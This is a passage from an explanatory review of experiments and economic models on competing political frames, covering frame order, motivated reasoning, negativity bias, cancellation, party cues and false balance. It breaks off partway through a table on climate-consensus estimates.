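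Among online readers, the delayed counterframe moved opinions more than the early, repeated one did, by 0.94 points compared with 0.37. Most campaign managers would presumably choose the early, repeated reply, since it gives the first frame less time to settle and the second more exposure.

Chong and Druckman attribute this to counterarguing, in which people think up objections to a message that challenges their opinion. Shortly after the first frame, online readers hold a fairly firm opinion. When they argue against an early counterframe, they go over their own reasons again, which makes the opinion firmer. When they see the counterframe again, they already have their objections ready. If the other side waits, the opinion weakens and the counterframe meets less resistance.

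An early reply can therefore hurt its sender in two ways. It keeps the first frame's effect from fading, which raises $d$ in the sum above, and it makes people more resistant to the reply itself, which lowers $r$.

Memory-based readers have no firm opinion to defend, so an early reply should not provoke them in the same way. Chong and Druckman conclude that the best schedule depends on how strong the audience's opinions are. A campaign would need to know this in advance, and most audiences include both people with strong opinions and people with weak ones.

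The explanation fits the numbers, but others would too. For example, online readers might have been irritated by an unwelcome argument that kept turning up. The exact ratio between 0.94 and 0.37 is also unreliable, because dividing 794 people by sequence and reading task leaves fairly small groups.

Waiting is also a good strategy only if little else happens in the meantime. In these experiments the researchers controlled which messages about the issue people read, so an opinion could weaken without being reinforced. Outside a laboratory, the first side can keep repeating its message, and people who have become interested can look for more information.

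### People who choose their own reading

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, tested what happens when people can choose for themselves. They recruited 547 Northwestern University students and older adults from the area for four weekly sessions between November 2010 and February 2011. The issue was whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. The frame in favour stressed inequalities in health care, and the frame against stressed costs. Pretest participants rated the two frames 5.82 and 6.07 out of 7 for effectiveness, so both were strong.

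In the first session, participants read two articles with one frame. In the fourth, they read two articles with the opposing frame. The groups differed in what they did in the two sessions between:

- One group read eight articles per session on subjects such as college football and 3-D films, with nothing about health care.
- A second group read eight articles per session, four of which repeated the health care frame from the first session.
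- A third group had 15 minutes per session to browse a website with 35 articles. Four used the frame they had already read, four used the opposing frame and six covered health care in other ways. The other 21 were about different subjects. Participants could read as many or as few as they liked.

The figures below are average support for universal government insurance on a seven-point scale. The control group averaged 4.90 in the first session and 4.95 in the last.

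| Middle two sessions | Inequality first, costs last | Costs first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on health care | 5.43 to 4.47 | 3.75 to 5.35 |
| First frame repeated | 5.63 to 5.40 | 3.50 to 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56 to 5.19 | 3.74 to 3.95 |

The top row shows the same recency effect as the urban growth study. People who had read nothing further about health care switched sides when the opposing frame arrived. A group that read one article from each side in the first session stayed close to the control group throughout, at 4.88 and 4.98.

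The other two rows show primacy. After the first session, the two free-choice groups, which had read opposing frames, were 1.82 points apart. They were still 1.24 points apart after each had read the other side's articles, so about two thirds of the difference remained. With repetition, about three quarters remained. One of these results is shaky, because the free-choice group that started with the inequality frame ended at 5.19, which is not significantly higher than the control group's 4.95.

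In the health care study, repeating the first frame made opinions harder to reverse, even though they did not become more extreme between the first and last sessions. The earlier experiments tested whether hearing a frame again pushes opinion further, and often found that it did so only slightly. That test alone would have missed the effect on reversal. The repetition was heavy, though, since participants who received it had read ten articles with the first frame and two with the second by the end.

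### Why did the first frame hold?

Druckman and colleagues attribute the free-choice result to motivated reasoning. People who want to protect an opinion look for material that supports it and find fault with material that does not, usually without noticing.

The participants' reading choices fit this account. Those who started with the inequality frame chose, on average, about one more article for universal insurance than against it in each session. Those who started with the costs frame chose more articles against it than for it, by an average of 0.70 in one session and 0.84 in the next. Because Druckman and colleagues assigned the first frame at random, this is good evidence that the frame caused the difference. Participants also became more certain of their opinions. Average certainty rose from 3.34 to 4.44 among free-choice readers who began with inequality, but barely changed among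 people who read nothing further on health care.

In the last session, participants rated how effective the new articles were. The free-choice and repetition groups rated the opposing articles lower than the control group rated the articles it read, but people who had read nothing in between did not rate them lower. Pretest participants thought the costs argument was highly effective, but people who had spent three weeks on the other side thought less of articles that made it. A pretest measures a frame's strength among people without that history, so it may overstate how well the frame will work as a late reply.

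It is less clear that the choice of articles caused the first opinion to last. Participants read about eight articles per session, but only about one used the inequality or costs frame on health care. It would be surprising if one slightly one-sided article a week did nearly as much as four assigned ones. In Druckman and colleagues' statistical model, the opinion people formed in the first session was by far the best predictor of their final opinion. Reading choices in the third session added a little, but this was significant only at a lenient threshold, and choices in the second session added nothing directly.

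The website's headlines might also explain part of the result. They announced the topic and frame of each article, so even people who clicked on football would have seen 14 headlines about health care, which could have reminded them of the opinion they already held. Researchers can't tell from this experiment, because it had no group that saw the headlines but could not choose what to read.

When people who had read both frames in the first session could choose what to read, they selected about as many articles on one side as on the other, and their average opinion hardly moved, from 4.67 to 4.52. So early exposure to both sides affected the opinion people gave that day and also prevented the tilt in later reading that followed a one-sided start. They still became more certain, as their average certainty rose from 3.42 to 4.10. Growing confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether somebody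 has been reading one side or both.

Participants who were more certain were also less interested in learning more. When the researchers offered at the end to email them more information about health plans, most of the groups that had chosen their reading or received repeated frames were less likely than the control group to accept. This lack of interest might help the effect of an early one-sided message last longer than three weeks, but the experiment stopped there.

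How far this extends to other issues depends on whether people care enough to read about them. Health care was close to the top of public concerns at the time, with about 10% of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem. The sample was also well informed about politics, and 68% were Democrats. Druckman and colleagues expect people to search less on issues that matter less to them, and therefore to show less primacy. They point to a field experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, where television advertisements had strong effects that soon disappeared. Few Texans were likely to read more about the race after seeing an advertisement that early in the campaign.

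### Are negative frames harder to undo?

So far, the order of frames has mattered because of what people did between hearing them or how they processed them. The content of the first frame could matter too. If bad news sticks in the mind more than good news, a critic who speaks first would be harder to counter than an advocate who speaks first.

The best direct tests use equivalency frames, like those in the disease problem. These frames are useful for studying order because neither can be a better argument than the other.

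Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, analysed the answers of 1,212 American adults in a preregistered experiment. Participants read about a state governor running for re-election after budget cuts that threatened 10,000 jobs. Half first read that 40% of the jobs had been saved, and the other half that 60% had been lost. Everyone rated the governor against an unnamed opponent, then read the opposite description and rated the governor again, all within a few minutes.

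Among participants who had no information about the candidates' parties, preferences moved by an average of 19.96 points on a 100-point scale when the description went from positive to negative, and by 12.17 points when it went from negative to positive. The difference is moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations.

Party labels did not detectably change the pattern. Some participants were told that the governor and the opponent belonged to opposite parties, and others that they belonged to the same party. People strongly preferred a governor from their own party, but the asymmetry between the two orders was similar. In Druckman's experiment with the disease problem, by contrast, party labels greatly reduced the effect of wording. The two results are compatible because labels could make people respond less to wording overall while bad news still affected them more than good news.

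Boydstun and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that negative frames are "stickier", so that people who start with one find it hard to think of the matter positively. But the two averages alone don't prove that order matters. For example, using invented numbers, people might rate the governor at 60 after reading only about jobs saved and at 28 after reading only about jobs lost, while everyone who reads both descriptions settles on 40, whichever came first. The first group then falls by 20 points and the second rises by 12, which is almost exactly the observed pattern. In this example, people give more weight to bad news whether they hear it first or second, so a critic gains nothing by going first.

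*When Good Is Stickier Than Bad* (Sparks and Ledgerwood, 2017) describes earlier studies by Ledgerwood and Boydstun that support stickiness more directly. Participants took longer to convert a negative description into a positive one than the reverse. We would expect this if the first description gets in the way of the second.

The asymmetry also has limits. The jobs in the governor experiment were a potential loss, and most framing research uses losses, such as deaths or fines. Sparks and Ledgerwood ran five studies that compared potential losses with potential gains. For example, a ten-cent charge for forgetting a shopping bag is a potential loss, and ten cents off for bringing one is a potential gain. Negative frames were stickier for losses, whereas positive frames were stickier for gains only if the situation was unfamiliar. Boydstun and colleagues also don't expect their result to hold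 for people over 50, because the tendency to dwell on bad news changes with age.

*Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* reports that the bias is weaker when the second description concerns a different thing, but not when only the name of the original changes. A politician hoping to escape a bad first impression of a policy would therefore need to replace the policy rather than just rename it.

This asymmetry probably doesn't carry over to arguments with different content. The health care experiment offers a rough check, because one of its frames criticised universal insurance and the other supported it. Among people who read nothing in between, those who began with the critical frame moved by 1.60 points when the favourable one arrived, while those who began with the favourable frame moved by only 0.96 when the critical one arrived. If negative frames were generally harder to undo, the second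 group should have moved more. This is weak evidence against a general rule, because the sample included many Democrats, who may have been glad of a reason to return to supporting universal insurance. But it does suggest that people's existing views on an issue can outweigh any extra staying power a negative frame has.

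## How well has cancellation held up across issues and studies?

The 2007 experiments covered two issues in one country. Researchers have since tested rival frames on other subjects, including energy, immigration and climate change, and there are now enough framing experiments of all kinds to average their results.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies in which frames competed. They conclude that politicians can influence people by framing issues, but only within limits, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe.

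Researchers commonly express the size of such an effect as d, which is the difference between two groups' average opinions divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small and a d of 0.5 as medium. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, those are differences of 0.3 and 0.75 points. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who read the favourable frame will be the more favourable of the two about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and 64% when d is 0.5, compared with 50% if the frame had no effect.

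By this measure, the strong frames about urban growth had exceptionally large effects. They left people about 1.8 points apart on the seven-point scale, which is a d of about 1.2 if the standard deviation was 1.5. That is more than twice the benchmark for a medium effect, so a typical frame has a much smaller effect for a rival frame to cancel.

### How much does competition reduce the effect?

The contrast between medium and small effects suggests that competition weakens framing, but the estimated reduction depends on which groups each average compares. A gap between two groups that read opposite frames includes the shifts caused by both frames, while a gap between one of those groups and a control group includes only one.

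Suppose, as an invented example, that two frames move opinion in opposite directions by a d of 0.2 each, and that people who read both also end up 0.2 away from the control group. Measured from the control group, competition has not reduced the effect. Comparing that 0.2 with the gap of 0.4 between the opposing frames would make it seem that competition had halved the effect.

An average across experiments also depends on whether the analyst records the direction of each difference or only its size. If the analyst records only size, chance alone produces a positive average, because two groups of 50 people who truly hold the same opinion will typically differ by a d of about 0.16. If the analyst keeps the direction, a study in which the favourable frame won and one in which the opposing frame won can average out to zero, although the frames cancelled in neither study. The average alone therefore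 doesn't show how often rival frames cancelled.

The experiments with competing frames may also have used different issues and arguments from those without them. An experiment that tests the same frames alone and in pairs, against one control group, avoids these problems.

### Six pairs of arguments about fracking

In *Many Voices in the Room*, Bayer and Ovodenko (2019) ran such an experiment on fracking, a drilling method that forces water, sand and chemicals into shale rock to release oil and gas. The 1,668 participants came from a nationally representative American panel. The three frames against fracking were that it may contaminate drinking water, that its consequences are uncertain and may include earthquakes, and that it diverts investment from solar and wind power. The two frames in favor were that it creates jobs and that it strengthens the country's energy security.

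Everyone read a neutral description of fracking. The control group read nothing else, while each of the other groups also read either one frame or one of the six possible pairs of opposing frames. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | No frame in favour | Jobs | Energy security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame against | 3.32 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| Water contamination | 2.42 | 3.07 | 2.60 |
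| Uncertain consequences | 2.68 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Diverted investment | 2.77 | 3.16 | 2.88 |

All five frames moved support in the expected direction when people read them alone. In four of the six pairs of frames, support did not differ significantly from the control group's, and Bayer and Ovodenko conclude that those frames neutralised each other. The other two pairs both included energy security. Support was well below the control group's when energy security was paired with water contamination, and somewhat below it when energy security was paired with diverted investment. The second result is less certain because it is not significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for the number of tests.

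The four apparent cancellations are uncertain too. Bayer and Ovodenko say their groups were large enough to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5). But the jobs frame had only about half that effect when people read it alone, so the study could easily have missed a remaining effect of similar size. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.4 points on each comparison with the control group. People who read about both water and jobs were 0.25 points less supportive than the control group, so the true difference could be anything from a drop of 0.65 to a rise of 0.15.

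All six pairs also ended up below the control group. Together, the 834 people who read a pair averaged 2.98, which is 0.34 points below the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.3. This suggests that the opposing frames usually had slightly more influence than the frames they were paired with. The evidence is not overwhelming, because all six comparisons use the same control group, and an unusually favourable control group would make every pair look negative.

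Single frames moved support by an average of 0.60 points from the control group, and pairs moved it by 0.34, so competition reduced the effect by a little over 40%. This is a fairer estimate than the 70% we would get by comparing the pairs with the average gap between opposing single frames, which was 1.14 points.

### When the arguments are unequal

Adding together the effects of the two individual frames predicts most of the fracking results. The water frame alone lowered support by 0.90 points and the jobs frame alone raised it by 0.46, so people who read both should end up 0.44 points below the control group. For four of the six pairs, the sum is within 0.2 points of the actual result. The other two pairs are the same two exceptions, where support fell further than the sum predicts.

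On this view, two frames cancel only if they are equally strong. Otherwise, the difference in strength leaves a framing effect. Chong and Druckman's theory also predicts that the stronger frame has more influence, so an uneven result fits their theory but contradicts the popular summary that hearing both sides makes framing effects disappear.

In a survey experiment on immigration, Benjamin Newman and colleagues presented some people with both a threatening account of immigration and an appeal to humanitarian concern (*Easing the heavy hand*, 2015). The humanitarian appeal overrode the threat. Negative frames therefore don't always prevail, although the critics' frame was stronger in the case of fracking.

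Equally strong frames are hard to identify beforehand. Bayer and Ovodenko pretested nearly ten arguments, kept the most powerful and used the ratings to check that they were comparable, but the effects in the main experiment still ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 points. The pretests had only 187 respondents, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, so the sample may have been too small or too unlike the national panel. Researchers who want to predict cancellation need better pretests.

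The energy security frame did about as well as the jobs frame when people read either one alone, but worse than the jobs frame when paired with two of the three opposing frames. A frame's effect when read alone may therefore not predict how well it does against rivals. The frame about diverted investment may have reminded readers that solar and wind power are also domestic, which weakens the energy security case for fracking but not the jobs case. That wouldn't explain the poor result against the water contamination frame, and with about 140 people per group, some of the pattern may be chance.

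A convincing test of cancellation would need far more people. Each group would need about 2,500 members to bring the margin of error down from 0.4 points to 0.1 on this scale. Few framing experiments have had groups anywhere near that large.

### When people follow their party

In the rally debate, each consideration favours one side, since hardly anyone argues for banning a rally in the name of free speech. In many policy debates, the same consideration can support either side. There are environmental arguments both for and against nuclear power, for example, so an opponent can either dispute an environmental claim directly or raise a different issue.

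Körösényi, Patkós and colleagues (2021) compared these two kinds of reply in *The potentials of heresthetic and rhetoric in an open framing situation*. (Heresthetic, a term from the political scientist William Riker, here means changing the dimension on which people judge an issue.) They asked 2,000 Hungarians about a plan to enlarge the country's only nuclear power plant, at Paks. Two frames were about the environment. The argument for the plan was that nuclear power replaces dirty coal plants, and the argument against it was about waste and accidents. The other two frames were about national independence. The argument for the plan was that nuclear power reduces the need for foreign oil and gas, and the argument against it was that the plant would depend on imported materials.

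Counterframes significantly changed opinions in five of the eight combinations, compared with the first frame alone. Among people who had read the environmental case for the plant, a direct rebuttal on environmental grounds lowered support by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale, while changing the subject to imported materials lowered it by 0.38. After a different first frame, only changing the subject worked. Neither reply had a significant effect on people who had first read about dependence on imported materials.

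Everyone in this study read both frames in one sitting, and the order of the frames made no difference. Order did matter in the studies that separated the frames by days or weeks.

Party loyalty mattered much more. In the control group, government voters gave the plan an average of 4.9 and opposition voters gave it 3.13. None of the frames mentioned a party, yet arguments against the plan moved only opposition voters, while the national independence argument moved government voters towards the plan. Among people who had first read an environmental frame, a counterframe supporting their own party's side shifted opinion by about a point, but one supporting the other side had no detectable effect.

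This is a problem for any definition of cancellation that uses average opinion. Suppose two equally large groups start at 5 and 3. Both read both sides, but each accepts only the argument it likes, so they move to 5.5 and 2.5. The overall average stays at 4, the same as a control group's, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the frames had cancelled. But both groups' opinions have moved, and the gap between them has grown from 2 points to 3.

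Sniderman and Theriault expected people who hear both sides to rely on their own values, but the Hungarian results suggest that they may rely on their party instead. We should be careful with this result, because splitting 13 groups by party leaves few people in each, and the frames made no significant difference among partisans who had first read about national independence. Hungary is also unusually polarised. Körösényi and colleagues expect similar results in other divided countries, or on issues that already divide the parties.

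### Ten days apart in Sweden

*Same News Frames, Different Issues* (Shehata, Glogger and colleagues, 2024) separated rival frames by ten days and compared climate change with a much less familiar issue, antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to drugs. At the start, 26% of participants said they did not know how antimicrobial resistance affects society, compared with 14% for climate change.

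The study began with 1,956 Swedes. Seven weeks after a first questionnaire, most of them read a news article that stressed either the economic consequences of one of the issues or its effects on public health. Ten days later, some read a second article with the same frame, some read one with the other frame, and some read nothing more.

The economic frame raised people's ratings of the issue's economic impact by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised the share who named an economic problem as the largest future problem from 2% to 7%. Ten days later, neither effect was detectable among people who had read nothing more. People who read the health article first and the economic one second gave the economy about as much importance as people who had read two economic articles.

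So the last frame dominated on both issues. This fits the recency effect Chong and Druckman found in the urban growth experiment, and the way memory-based readers behaved in their Patriot Act study. There was no sign of the resistance that online readers showed.

The comparison is limited, though, because the two Swedish frames didn't directly oppose each other. Resistant bacteria can both cause deaths and be expensive. Shehata and colleagues also measured beliefs about the consequences rather than support for a policy. Their study shows that the first frame did not protect people against the second, but it can't show that a rival frame removed the first frame's effect, because that effect faded even without competition.

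The outcome measure may also favour recency. Someone who has just read about costs can easily name costs as a problem, whatever they think the government should do. Shehata and colleagues explain their results by accessibility, meaning that the latest article briefly brought economic considerations to mind. An attitude reached by reasoning might last longer.

### Had people already heard the arguments?

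In experiments on famous issues, researchers treat the control group as people who have heard no frame, but many of its members will have heard the main arguments long before the study. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper called this pretreatment in a 2012 article, *Learning more from political communication experiments*. They showed that it can change what an experiment finds, using one study in which they controlled what people were exposed to beforehand and another in which the earlier exposure had occurred naturally.

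Pretreatment, or exposure to a frame before the study, can make framing look weak. If a campaign has already moved people as far as it can, another paragraph on the same theme will have no effect, even though the argument was powerful when they first heard it.

Cancellation also means something different on a well-known issue, where the control group may have heard both sides years ago. If people who read both frames give the same answers as the control group, this may show only that reminding people of a familiar debate doesn't change their opinions. It would not show that hearing both sides for the first time has the same result as hearing neither.

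The fracking experiment gives some reason to think that familiar arguments can still work. Three months earlier, 77% of respondents had said they had heard of fracking, and Bayer and Ovodenko had asked them for the strongest arguments on each side. Water contamination came up in 36% of the answers about arguments against fracking, and diverted investment in only 1%. If familiar frames had lost their effect, the water frame should have done worse than the investment frame, but it did much better. However, people presumably name the arguments they find convincing, so familiarity and strength are hard to separate here.

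The Swedish study is a better test because it used the same kinds of frame on a familiar issue, climate change, and an unfamiliar one, antimicrobial resistance. Shehata and colleagues estimated that the economic frame multiplied the odds of naming an economic problem on the open question by about ten for antimicrobial resistance and by about two for climate change. On the rating scale, however, the effects were about the same for both issues.

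Individual certainty mattered more consistently. People who were sure of their beliefs at the start moved less on both measures. On the rating scale, the economic frame's estimated effect was almost 0.5 points for the least certain people and under 0.2 for the most certain. This supports Druckman and Leeper's concern, because an average can combine people who are easy to move with people whose minds are made up.

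Even a careful comparison of two issues can mislead, because the issues may differ in more than familiarity, as climate change and antimicrobial resistance do. Following one issue as it becomes better known would avoid this problem. Gramacho, Vidigal and Stabile (2025), in *Issue Framing Effects Across Information Environments*, did this with Brazil's 2019 pension reform, studying framing effects over 40 months, before and after the issue became prominent. They also analysed 2,862 newspaper articles and 47 hours of the country's most watched television news programme. Analysing news coverage lets researchers measure how prominent an issue was before an experiment, which in most studies they have to guess.

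### Emphasis or new information?

A second challenge comes from Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus, who argued in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. Framing experiments usually vary both. The water frame, for example, stressed water and also cited a published study that had found contaminated drinking water in a Pennsylvania county. The jobs frame cited an estimate that fracking had supported more than two million American jobs.

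In the weighted-sum model, a frame can change the weights through emphasis or the evaluations through information. Rival frames can cancel out either way, because two rival emphases can pull the weights back to where they started, and good and bad news of equal importance can offset each other. So we can't infer which process was at work from the fact that opinion returned to the control group's level.

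The Hungarian rebuttals are hard to explain by emphasis alone. The environmental cases for and against the nuclear plant stressed the same consideration, so the rebuttal gave readers little reason to shift weight from the environment to something else. It told them about accidents and waste, and support fell by 0.81 points. Körösényi and colleagues also measured how much people cared about the environment and national independence after reading, and these general attitudes barely changed even when opinions of the plant did. This is only modest evidence against emphasis, because questions about general attitudes are a crude measure of how people weigh considerations in one particular decision.

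Some evidence suggests that frames do more than give people new information. Lecheler and de Vreese's articles about Bulgaria and Romania gave the same information under different frames, yet readers' opinions ended up more than a point apart. In the fracking study, people who had already named water contamination as the main risk responded more strongly to the water frame than others did. If the frame worked only by telling people something new, they should have responded less. Bayer and Ovodenko call this result tentative, and it may partly reflect a general dislike of fracking, since these people were also less supportive than others after reading the energy security frame.

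The cleanest experiment would give everyone the same facts and vary only which ones the text emphasizes. Many studies of competitive framing don't do this, so their results are about competing messages that each combine emphasis with information. This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to let a second speaker reply, because real speakers use both. It does matter for predicting the effect of further messages, because a fact can surprise a person only once, while a speaker can redirect that person's attention repeatedly.

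### When few people hear the other side

Dual exposure also requires both sides to reach people. Dennis Chong and Yael Wolinsky-Nahmias studied American campaigns over growth and conservation and found that real campaigns are often lopsided. One side may have more money or better organisation, or its opponent may never start campaigning.

In Chong and Druckman's experiments, one strong frame beat two weak ones, but every participant read both sides, and a better argument can't help people who never hear it.

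The fracking results can illustrate how much this matters. The water frame was about twice as powerful as the jobs frame, and people who read both ended up 0.25 points below the control group. Now imagine a campaign in which 70% of people hear only about jobs, 10% hear only about water and 20% hear both. If each group responds as it did in the experiment, the average change in support is

$$0.7(0.46) + 0.1(-0.90) + 0.2(-0.25) \approx +0.18$$

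Support for fracking rises, even though the argument against it is stronger and prevails among people who hear both. If everyone heard both, support would fall. The percentages are invented, and real people would talk to one another and spread arguments between these groups. Still, a campaign with the weaker case can gain more by keeping people from hearing its opponent than by improving its own argument.

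## Does hearing both sides make judgments more accurate, or only more moderate?

Most experiments on rival frames ask for opinions on questions with no correct answer, such as whether to allow a rally or limit building, so they can't measure accuracy. When people who heard both sides end up, on average, at the control group's position, this shows that the frames had little net influence on the average opinion, but not that anybody judged well.

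The control mean is only what people thought before the researchers gave them any arguments. Suppose limits on growth in a town would greatly raise housing prices and preserve hardly any open space. People who read strong frames on both sides and ended up at the control group's 0.57 would mildly favour a bad plan.

Chong and Druckman warn against confusing strong frames with sound ones. A frame can be strong because it is exaggerated, or because it relies on a lie that plays on people's fears.

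Even when a question has no correct answer, a person's position can fit their own values well or badly. Chong and Druckman use the term "true preferences" for, roughly, the positions people would take if they had weighed the alternatives against what they care about. A group average can't show whether competition brings people closer to their true preferences. Suppose two people care mostly about free speech and two mostly about safety. Without any frame, all four rate their support for allowing the rally at a noncommittal 4 out of 7. After hearing both sides, the first two answer 6 and the others answer 2. The average is still 4, but each person's answer now fits their values.

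The party split over the Hungarian nuclear plant could look much the same in the data as a split based on values, but it is less encouraging, because people can follow a party without consulting their values. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure people's values beforehand and check whether their positions match those values more closely after they hear both sides. A return to the control mean neither supports nor undermines Sniderman and Theriault's argument that people fall back on their values, because that argument is about how closely positions match values.

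### A judge who can be wrong

A juror or someone checking software has a right answer to find. A simple hypothetical model shows how rival frames could affect their judgments.

Two sides argue for opposite answers, one of which is true. The judge starts out 50% sure of each. It is convenient to express belief as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of the false one. At 50% the log-odds are 0. The true side's frame adds $t$ and the false side's frame subtracts $f$, so a judge who hears both believes the truth with probability

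$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - f)}}$$

If the judge hears only one side, the other side's term drops out. The table compares judges who hear both sides with judges who hear one side picked at random.

| Strength of frames | Hears true side only | Hears false side only | One side at random (average) | Hears both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 1.2, false 0.8 | 77% | 31% | 54% | 60% |
| True 0.8, false 1.2 | 69% | 23% | 46% | 40% |
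| Both 1.0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |

Hearing both sides increases the advantage of whichever side has the stronger frame. It raises the average belief in the truth from 54% to 60% when the true side's frame is stronger, and lowers it from 46% to 40% when the false side's is. When the frames are equally strong, the judge returns to 50%, which is moderate but the same as hearing neither side.

The difference is larger if the judge has to pick an answer. A judge who hears only one side accepts it, and so is right half the time in every row, while a judge who hears both is always right in the first row and always wrong in the second. Over many cases, hearing both sides produces more correct decisions only if the true side has the stronger frame more than half the time. Researchers would need to measure how often it does in debates between AI systems.

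Moderation has some value of its own, because a judge who has heard one side is often confidently wrong. One way to account for confidence is to square the distance between the judge's belief and the truth, so that large errors are penalized disproportionately. With equal frames, the average penalty is 0.30 for judges who hear one side and 0.25 for judges who hear both, even though hearing both has taught them nothing about which answer is true. By this measure, if cases are a mixture of the first two rows, hearing both sides is better if the true side has the stronger frame in more than about one case in eight.

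Hearing both sides can pull a judge back to 50% confidence. This is useful if the judge can then investigate further, but a judge who must accept or reject the work today would do no better than a coin toss.

The model assumes that the shifts add up. This was roughly true of four of the six pairs of arguments about fracking, but not of the contrast effect, in which a weak opposing frame increased support for the side it opposed. The model also assumes that the judge ignores the speakers' interests. A speaker who would argue for the same answer whether or not it was true reveals little by arguing for it. But a judge who distrusts both speakers equally will still favor the same answer. If the judge halves every shift, the 60% in the first row becomes 55% and the 40% in the second becomes 45%. To do better, the judge would have to work out what each speaker has left out.

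### When rivals bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It assumes the information is verifiable, which in models of this kind means that a party can be vague or leave things out but cannot lie.

Suppose a contractor's software passes 60 of 100 tests. The contractor may truthfully say that it passes "at least 60" or "at least 30". A sceptical customer reasons that a contractor with a better result would have said so, and reads "at least 60" as exactly 60. This customer doesn't need a second speaker, but must know that the contractor has run the tests and wants the number to look high. A more trusting customer might take "at least 60" to mean about 80. If a competitor who has seen the results adds that the software passes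 "at most 60", even the trusting customer learns that it passes exactly 60.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and what the parties want. When the decision maker is neither, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for a lack of knowledge or sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as the contractor's and the competitor's are. The whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known.

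Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, also economists, asked instead what evidence rivals will choose to produce. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) gives the example of a criminal trial. Out of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and each can commission any investigation at no cost.

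If only the prosecutor investigates, the prosecutor's best choice is a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge fully understands the test but still gets 30 verdicts wrong. If only the defence investigates, it produces no evidence, so the probability of guilt stays at 30% and the judge acquits everyone, again getting 30 verdicts wrong.

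When both lawyers take part, the judge learns the truth in every case, because as long as the judge could still get a verdict wrong, one of them gains by revealing more. The defence gains by commissioning a test that identifies any innocent people who would otherwise be convicted, and the prosecutor gains by exposing any guilty people who would otherwise be acquitted.

This depends on the lawyers having nothing they both want to hide. In a variation, the defendant is a terrorist who has confessed, and the verdict depends on whether the CIA obtained the confession through torture. Both lawyers would prefer to keep the CIA's methods secret from terrorist organisations. If they care enough about this, they can reach a point where neither wants to reveal more and the judge is still unsure, for instance only 75% confident either way, even though the lawyers still disagree about the verdict.

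Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two companies that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either let customers find out whether its drug works for them or say nothing. The table shows the percentage of all customers who buy from each company, with Company 1 first.

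| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

Whatever Company 2 does, Company 1 sells more by saying nothing, because a customer who learns that its drug won't work buys from Company 2 or buys neither drug. The same is true for Company 2, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal everything, and customers would be better off.

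The problem disappears if each company can also publish evidence about the other's drug, since each then has a reason to expose its competitor. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that if each party could by itself reveal everything that all of them could reveal together, competition can't leave people with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. But competing parties might reveal different facts from colluding ones, and those facts might be less useful.

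Wu and Ye (2021), also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, tested this kind of model in the laboratory. The experiment compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two senders revealed more in total. This is encouraging, especially because in theory taking turns can lead senders to reveal less, since each may keep quiet for fear of what a reply would bring out.

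These results differ from the log-odds example, where competition helped the false side as readily as the true one, because the parties in the economists' models present evidence. A defence lawyer can commission a test that clears an innocent client, but no honest test will clear a guilty one. Such evidence gives the true side an advantage that a frame about "a sense of community" doesn't. If speakers can misreport, even at some disadvantage to themselves, the true side's advantage shrinks and part of the truth may stay hidden.

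Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the judge is an ideal reasoner who can process any amount of information without effort, so nobody can drown out good evidence with useless messages. The most a party can do to hinder the judge is to say nothing. Chong and Druckman's participants came close to this ideal in one respect, since two weak frames did not drown out a strong one. But they read only a few short texts, and ordinary readers often have to judge claims they can't check.

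### When equal time misleads

Most people can't evaluate climate models themselves, so a reasonable shortcut is to ask what the experts think. News coverage that gives a mainstream scientist and a dissenter equal space can mislead people who use this shortcut. Critics call such coverage false balance or "bothsidesism". Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) gives coverage of climate change and COVID-19 as examples.

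False balance helps separate moderation from accuracy because the share of experts who agree is a matter of fact. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A reader who hears both sides and concludes that these scientists are evenly split has made a moderate but very inaccurate judgment.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this with 714 Americans. One group read a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and others rejected it and offered other explanations. A control group read no article. Everyone then estimated the level of agreement among scientists on a slider from 0 to 100%.

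| What people read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
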